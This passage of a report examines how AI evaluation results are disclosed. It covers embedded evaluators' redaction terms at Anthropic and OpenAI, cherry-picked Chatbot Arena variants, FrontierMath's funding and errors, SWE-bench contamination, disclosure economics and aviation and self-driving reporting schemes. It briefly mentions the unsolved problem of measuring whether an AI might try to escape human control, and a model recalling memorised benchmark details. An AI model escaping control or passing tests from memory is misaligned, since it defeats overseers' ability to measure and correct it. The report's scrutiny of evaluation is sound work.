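Developers would probably show outsiders much less without confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But evaluators who want to examine training data and unreleased models are asking for what competitors would most like to have.

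Silence also gives the developer time to prepare a fix. If an evaluator finds faults in an early version and the developer removes them before release, reporting them early could mislead customers about the product they buy.

The main objection is that the developer under examination controls the verdict, because it chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator sees and can end the relationship. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. She also criticised the usual practice of companies writing their own tests and grading themselves, in a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. An outside evaluator improves on this only if the company can't choose which results the public sees.

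Whether a confidentiality agreement makes banks safer depends on how many weaknesses the company repairs, as a made-up case shows. Say the fraud model has ten weaknesses. Testers who sign an agreement and see the company's logs would find eight, while independent researchers with ordinary accounts would find three and publish them. If the company repairs six of the eight and says nothing about the rest, banks face four weaknesses that they don't know about. Without the agreement, they would face seven unknown weaknesses, plus three that both banks and thieves had read about, so the agreement leaves the banks safer. But if the company repairs only one of the eight, nine weaknesses remain and the banks know of none. Anyone who defends confidentiality because it leads to repairs therefore needs evidence that the repairs happen, and the agreement may prevent the testers from providing it.

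### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

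More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out evaluators' conditions, including control of their findings and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators also argued that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic had just named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic would pay for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group.

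Despite these promises, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

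Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Six METR staff have the highest level, which adds access like an employee's but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models.

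Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under these new conditions. The report examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although some were hard to describe without revealing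 the evidence itself.

So redaction categories that are narrow on paper can still cover most of the evidence. This is partly because the evidence concerned how a company speeds up its research, which its competitors want to know. A report on an ordinary weakness, such as missed payments, should need fewer redactions. METR's right to describe the gaps worked as intended, since readers know how much is missing and why. But they can't judge the evidence for themselves, which METR said had "multiple plausible interpretations".

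Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners apply established rules, and the science of AI risk has few. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. If she is right, a trusted evaluator's conclusion is a poor substitute for the evidence, because other researchers need the evidence to work out how to evaluate these systems well.

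On 16 November, OpenAI named its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail, and the table compares those terms with METR's two arrangements.

| Assessment | What the evaluator may publish | What the developer can keep out | May the evaluator reveal the omission? |
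|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October | Its own findings, with no veto | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Yes, and it may say whether the redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Yes, and it may explain the effect on its conclusions |
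| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November | One report, under its own editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain confidentiality limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a weakness that had left no written trace, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined.

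Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more significant restriction. Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models. Apollo argued for embedded evaluation because serious failures can arise long before release, so this rule withholds from the public results about some of the systems that outsiders most need to examine. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company, will receive the full findings.

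Critics have focused on OpenAI's control over access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can approve members of some teams and choose which employees Apollo may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and the choice of evaluators, but thinks the assessments fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

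Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are due to start in early December 2026. It can ask for more access during that time, and it has committed to publishing what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

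## Can a capability result be trusted when the failures are withheld?

Developers publish many capability results themselves, in system cards and launch announcements. Readers of these don't even have an outside evaluator's redacted report. They see a benchmark name and a score, and often learn little about how the developer got that score.

### What a reader needs besides the score

The fraud company's figure of 95 in 100 is accurate for its own test, but a scientist checking it would first ask for a list of the payments the model missed. About a quarter of those missed payments are small, so anyone with the list would soon notice the pattern.

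Failed items can also expose faults in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of the questions that leading language models got wrong on a range of benchmarks. On some benchmarks every recorded failure was genuine, while on another 93% came from errors in the benchmark. After the researchers cleaned up the questions, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, and the faulty questions had made these real weaknesses harder to see.

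A reader also needs to know how many attempts the model made. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, tried 48 very hard mathematics problems. It solved six in each run and eight different problems across both. A developer could correctly report either 13% or 17%, as long as it said how many runs it had counted. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gives a similar warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved more than 90% of the corrected questions on every benchmark at least once in four tries. Its average score on a single try is a better guide for a physicist who will ask only once.

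Test conditions also affect results. On FrontierMath, Epoch lets models run code and use up to a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per problem. It raised this limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. Technical faults can also be counted as wrong answers. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it marked 10 of 290 answers wrong because the connection to Google's servers had failed repeatedly.

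Somebody else should be able to repeat the test on the same model. Deep Blue's six games were hard to interpret partly because IBM retired the machine before anyone could repeat the test.

### The best of 27

Suppose a developer has trained 27 variants of a model, all equally good, and publishes only the highest score. Each variant can answer 80% of all possible questions of some kind, but its score on a particular test will be a little higher or lower by luck. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. For a test of 500 questions it is

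√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Each of 27 equally good variants scores 80% on average, but the highest score among them is about two standard errors more, or 83.6%.

| Variants tested | Expected overstatement, in standard errors | Published score, 500 questions | Published score, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.8% | 86.2% |
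| 27 | 2.00 | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.0% | 89.0% |

These figures assume that each variant gets its own random set of questions. If all the variants answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score alike, so choosing the best variant inflates the reported score less.

This is selective reporting: publishing favourable results and leaving out the others. The developer reported its winning score accurately, so a reader can't find the fault by checking that score against the logs. The reader needs the other 26 scores, or at least needs to know that there were 27 in total, which is enough to make a rough correction.

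Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the best one is also a sensible way to find a good model. If true ability varies between variants as much as luck does, the best of 27 scores will be about 2.8 standard errors above the average, with half of that lead due to ability and half to luck.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 comes from a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from which opponents it beats. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

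*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some developers had tested unreleased variants under false names and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 between January and March. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

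To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise, in this case by four places.

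LMArena had a better objection to the paper's largest number. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported that 10 variants would raise the best score by about 100 points. LMArena replied that this result depended on an assumption about how widely the variants' scores would spread, and that nothing in the Arena's data supported it. Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of only about 50 points for 20 variants, which can't follow from the same assumption. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

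The experiment's margins of error, about ±21 points, suggest a gain between these figures. They correspond to a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical variants with as few votes would gain about 21 points. More votes would make each score more precise and shrink the gain towards LMArena's figure. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta's choice gained, because the scores of the discarded variants are private.

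LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as visitors cast new votes on the released model, which is true but takes a while. If 3,000 lucky votes added 11 points to a score, about 6.6 points would remain after 2,000 new votes. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. A developer's own test on a fixed set of questions has no new votes to correct it.

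Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test in private. LMArena replied that it had always published results only for publicly available models. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* had mentioned "preview testing" with developers, but LMArena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that they could test several variants, which suggests that the old one had not been clear.

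Private testing also gives developers data on their models' failures, because those that provide their own connection to the site can collect every request sent to their models. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but that would not have changed the result they got from submitting two identical copies of a model.

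The rules have since become stricter. By April 2026, the site, now called Arena, treated an unreleased model's score as preliminary. The developer also had to promise publicly that people could use the model within two weeks of the score's appearance. This makes it easier to check that the model on the leaderboard is the one customers get.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each score could be accurate, but together they would describe a product that nobody could obtain, because no single model had achieved them all.

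### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

Readers of FrontierMath results did not know who had paid for the test or who could see the answers. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, but its paper first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25%.

A user of the forum LessWrong then complained, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements to stop the problems leaking, and many people had assumed that no AI company would see the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing its funding source or OpenAI's access to much of the data. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

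Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch could publish any model's results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch had also been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but told only some of them.

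OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, and commenters on LessWrong wanted the promise in writing. Some of them noticed that the promise left a gap, because a developer that has the problems can test many versions of a model on them and keep whatever changes raise the score, without ever training on them. Other developers couldn't do this because they didn't have the problems.

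Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that he thought OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released version for speed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three other possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer. The two tests also used different sets of problems (180 for OpenAI, 290 for Epoch), which may have affected the scores.

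These explanations are all innocent, and the gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the test. But they concern conditions that readers needed to know in December, when the 25% was news. Some researchers stopped using the results. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a survey of AI in mathematical research, leaves out OpenAI's FrontierMath scores because outsiders could not easily verify them. If OpenAI's score was honest, secrecy about its access made the score less useful to the company.

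Later results give some evidence about whether the access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with results on problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld.

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (easier) | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
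| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. A large advantage from access would be hard to reconcile with the second row, where the model did better on problems that OpenAI had never received. However, the withheld sets are too small to rule out a moderate advantage. On Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way, so the true advantage could be anything from −5 to 25 points.

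Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, and Epoch disclosed that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

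### Why the questions themselves should stay secret

Epoch still had good reason to keep FrontierMath off the internet. A held-out test set is a set of questions kept secret so that developers can't train systems on them, and it works only while it stays secret. Developers collect enormous amounts of training data from the web and can include published questions without noticing. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test and can work out 60% of the rest, it will score 68% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), and nobody could tell from the score alone which answers came from memory.

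SWE-bench Verified is a public test that lost its value in this way. It has 500 programming tasks based on real repairs to open-source software, and OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company stopped using it. OpenAI had given GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to draw remembered details from three other models: one of its own, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce original repairs or exact task descriptions for some tasks.

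OpenAI first became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One required a particular setting that the task description never mentioned, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

Keeping questions hidden takes continuing effort, because anyone who tests a commercial model normally has to send the questions to its developer's servers. To avoid this, Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's machines, and encountered far more technical errors.

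Held-out questions, which are kept from the developer before the test, are the best case for secrecy in testing, but they justify little of it. A developer can still publish how many variants it tried, what settings it used and what kinds of question its model failed without publishing the questions themselves.

### Errors in the tests

Outsiders can't check hidden questions, which is a serious drawback because even a public test can have many faults, as the same OpenAI audit shows. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the automatic checks required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that nobody had asked for.

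About 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. A perfect programmer who could neither guess nor remember the hidden requirements might therefore have scored only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the last few points that developers were competing over may have measured memory more than skill.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since a contaminated test can inflate its rivals' scores. But the tasks are public and OpenAI published examples, so those rivals could check its conclusion.

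OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that it was faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks broken, and software engineers put the number at 249. Some checks rejected good repairs, while others accepted incomplete ones.

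FrontierMath had even more errors, but for most of its existence almost nobody besides the people who wrote and reviewed its problems could have found them, because only 12 of the 350 problems were public. Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. On that basis, it estimated that about a fifth of the problems were beyond the models available at the time.

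In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the total. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models ranked in much the same order afterwards but scored higher across the board. The errors had therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they had made readers who used FrontierMath to judge what AI could not yet do too pessimistic.

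Publishing the problems would probably have exposed some of the errors sooner, since mathematicians enjoy finding mistakes in each other's answers. But SWE-bench had been public since 2023, and many of its faults survived both that exposure and OpenAI's clean-up in 2024. The audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* also found errors in all six physics benchmarks it examined, and benchmark errors caused 63% of the apparent failures it checked. Its experts think such errors may be hard to eliminate as benchmarks grow.

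Epoch's correction suggests that a secret test can be repaired if its owner pays for enough checking and discloses the errors it finds. Epoch published how many problems it had changed and kept the old version's page and its log of fixes online. A developer with its own private test has less reason to do this. If the errors make its model look better, correcting them loses it a selling point, and nobody outside the company will ask for a correction.

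### What silence tells an outsider

An outsider who can't see the failures can still learn something from a developer's choice to withhold them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller's silence should reveal that its product is poor, if the seller knows the product's quality, can prove it at no cost, and may stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would do better by publishing. With only the lower half still silent, buyers would assume 0.25, and everyone above 0.25 would publish too. This would repeat at 0.125 and below until only the worst developer had no reason to publish.

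Publishing failure data isn't free, however, because competitors can use it. Robert Verrecchia added such a cost in 1983. Call it c, on the same scale as quality, and let t be the quality at which a developer is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Buyers judge all silent developers at their average quality, t ÷ 2. A developer at the threshold would get t − c by speaking, so

t − c = t ÷ 2, which gives t = 2c.

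If c is 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent, and buyers judge them all at 0.1.

| Developer's quality | Value of publishing (quality − 0.1) | Value of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1 | Silent |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Silent |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.1 | Indifferent |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | Publishes |

The developer at 0.15 is better than buyers think, but proving it would cost more than the improved reputation is worth. As the cost c rises, buyers rate silent developers higher. When c is 0.3, all developers below 0.6 stay silent and buyers judge them at 0.3. When c is 0.5 or above, no developer publishes, so buyers learn nothing from silence.

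A reader should ask how much a competitor would gain from the missing item. The exact inputs that defeat a fraud model might help a rival improve its own product, so a good company could reasonably withhold them. The number of variants a developer tested before choosing which score to report would help a rival very little, so a developer that withholds it is most likely doing so because the number is embarrassing.

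The theory also holds only if buyers notice that something is missing. Before December 2024, few readers of a FrontierMath score had any reason to ask about OpenAI's access to the answers. Even people who know that a seller is withholding information tend to overestimate the seller's quality, as participants acting as buyers did in laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin.

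A developer may also have nothing to report because it never ran the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility lets developers hide bad results. Suppose publishing is free again, but half of all developers haven't measured their quality and buyers can't tell which. The products with no published result now include untested ones, which average 0.5, and ones whose developers know they are bad. The threshold for publishing is then about 0.41, so a developer with a result of 0.35 can stay silent and buyers will think it may not have run the test.

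A bank can make it harder for a fraud-detection company to hide failures by asking whether it has tested its model on payments under £10. If the company says no, the bank knows to run its own test. If the company refuses to answer even though it has no reason to hide a "no", it has probably run the test, and the bank can conclude, as Grossman and Milgrom would have, that the results were bad.

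## What does public error reporting achieve, and what does it cost those who report?

Error reporting covers failures that outsiders would not know to ask about. A bank, for example, can ask about payments under £10 only if it has already thought of them. People who see something go wrong report it to an organisation, which collects the reports and publishes what others can use. US aviation has done this since the 1970s without revealing who made each mistake. Companies that build self-driving cars must report under their own names, while AI developers have often decided for themselves when to disclose failures.

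### A near miss that other airlines never heard about

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, after a pilot and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

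The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. After six months the programme had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates. The airline pilots' union insisted that someone else receive the information and proposed NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

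### What happens to a report

Anyone, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report an unsafe event or a hazard. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and combine it with any others about the same event. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, return the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let its analysts hold jobs with the FAA or an airline.

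The reports that analysts select for full study go into a database that anyone can search. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and occasional research papers. When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organisation responsible, such as an airport.

A reader of the database can learn that pilots confuse two taxiways at an airport without learning which pilots did. Other pilots need to know about the taxiways but don't need the names. An AI developer would find it harder to report a useful lesson anonymously. Scientists could learn from an anonymous report that a fraud model misses small payments, but a bank needs to know whether it bought that model.

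Adversaries are also less of a problem in aviation than in fraud detection. Hardly anybody profits from a confusing runway marking, so NASA can publish a report of one without helping a criminal. The scheme's confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes such as hijacking. NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names still attached.

### Why pilots confess

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what reporters get in return. Apart from reports of crimes and accidents, the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension under four conditions:

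- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Suppose a pilot has strayed into restricted airspace by mistake. The penalty would be a 60-day suspension, and the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out from somebody else.

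| The pilot's choice | Chance that the FAA identifies the pilot | Expected suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 5% | 3 days |
| Tell the FAA, with no protection | 100% | 60 days |
| Tell NASA within ten days and qualify for the waiver | 5% | 0 days |

Even a pilot who cares only about keeping their certificate has good reason to report mistakes to NASA. The FAA gives up the chance to punish some careless people, and in exchange it learns about mistakes, most of which it would never have discovered.

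### Does the scheme make flying safer?

NASA's aviation reporting system has persuaded people to report. It received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total had passed two million by the end of that year. These numbers don't measure how dangerous flying is, because reporting is voluntary and has become easier. Crews can now file online, and companies can forward reports from their internal schemes.

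Some reports have led to specific repairs. After a NASA alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led an FAA office to arrange for a chart to be corrected because it showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. But NASA chose these examples as successes, and it cannot order repairs. By the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports, and the examples don't show how many of them led to a repair.

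The number of accidents the scheme has prevented is even harder to estimate. Crashes became rarer while it was running, but airlines also got better equipment. Soon after the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016) tested whether US airlines learned from past events, using data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses with obvious danger, but not after those without clear signs of it. Reporting systems exist largely to collect the less obvious near misses, so airlines may ignore the reports from which they could learn the most.

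### The warnings around Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presents the safety data that National Transportation Safety Board investigators gathered. Before the collision, people had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The reports went to several systems, including the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). They described problems that all resembled the circumstances of the accident: complicated airspace, trouble with radio communication, controllers covering two positions at once, and helicopters flying above the recommended altitude.

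The FAA also had aircraft position data, which did not depend on voluntary reports. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, counts 4,067 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which a helicopter on one of two routes came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane. In 348 of these, the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other.

Price found that the organisations involved had limited awareness of these data. The FAA's guidance for its air traffic organisation didn't call for sharing information about hazards with outsiders, and the Army's safety system had no record of any near misses near the airport. A working group had proposed changes to the helicopter route, but nobody adopted them. In 2024 Congress approved ten more daily flights at the airport, apparently without knowing about the near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls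 at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident included the FAA's failure to review available data and to act on recommendations. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts, which it could have done years earlier.

Secrecy was only part of the failure here. Good Morning America found ASRS reports in which airline crews described helicopters flying too close, and the FAA told the programme that such reports were one of many sources it used. No one with the power to close the route acted on the warnings, even though some were public. A fraud-detection company that published its small-payment gap in a system card would have the same problem if no bank employee had the job of reading system cards.

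Confidential reporting had not removed the fear of speaking up either. Price names fear of retaliation for raising safety issues as one of the faults in the FAA's air traffic organisation.

### How disengagement reports became a league table

Regulators faced a harder case with self-driving cars, because the companies that report failures also compete for passengers and investors. Since 2014 California has required companies testing these cars on public roads to report each "disengagement", meaning each time the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state publishes the reports every year.

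Journalists soon turned the disengagement reports into rankings. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in 2019 Waymo drove an average of 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise drove 12,221. But the state's data contained only 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise. With counts that small, chance alone would typically shift the ratio between two equally good companies' averages by about 15%, nearly twice the actual gap of 8%.

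Differences in where companies test can mislead readers more than chance does. In the made-up example below, company B does better than company A on both kinds of road but drives mostly in the city.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles per disengagement | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| City miles per disengagement | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Miles driven in suburbs and city | 800,000 and 200,000 | 200,000 and 800,000 |
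| Total disengagements | 90 | 168 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 11,111 | 5,952 |

A newspaper that printed only the last row would rank the worse company first by a wide margin. Company B could raise its score by moving its tests to the suburbs, but it would learn less there. The law firm Fenwick makes this objection in an article that quotes Waymo's complaint that the figure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. A company could also raise its score by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over.

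The Robot Report acknowledged the companies' criticism and noted that the companies supplied the numbers themselves, but called the reports the best information available without a standard test. That view was reasonable at the time. The reports at least included miles driven, which many later crash statistics lack. However, they left out cars operating under a commercial permit, so they covered less and less of a leading company's driving as it moved from testing to carrying passengers.

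In February 2026, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* stated that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Two months later, its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules that focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Some of the rules are taking effect in stages. The DMV's statement of reasons explains that companies had been overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

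The new measures should be harder to misread, but they can still give the wrong impression. For example, a car that correctly brakes hard to avoid a child adds one to the company's count of hard-braking events.

### What the federal crash reports contain

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving under some conditions, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person must keep watching the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

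NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the requirements, effective 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compares the old rules with the new ones.

| Requirement | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 day | 5 days |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | All | Damage likely above $1,000, no other vehicle involved, or the automated car struck something |
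| Driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but nothing more serious happened | Reported | Not reported |
| Months without a new crash | A report saying so | No report |
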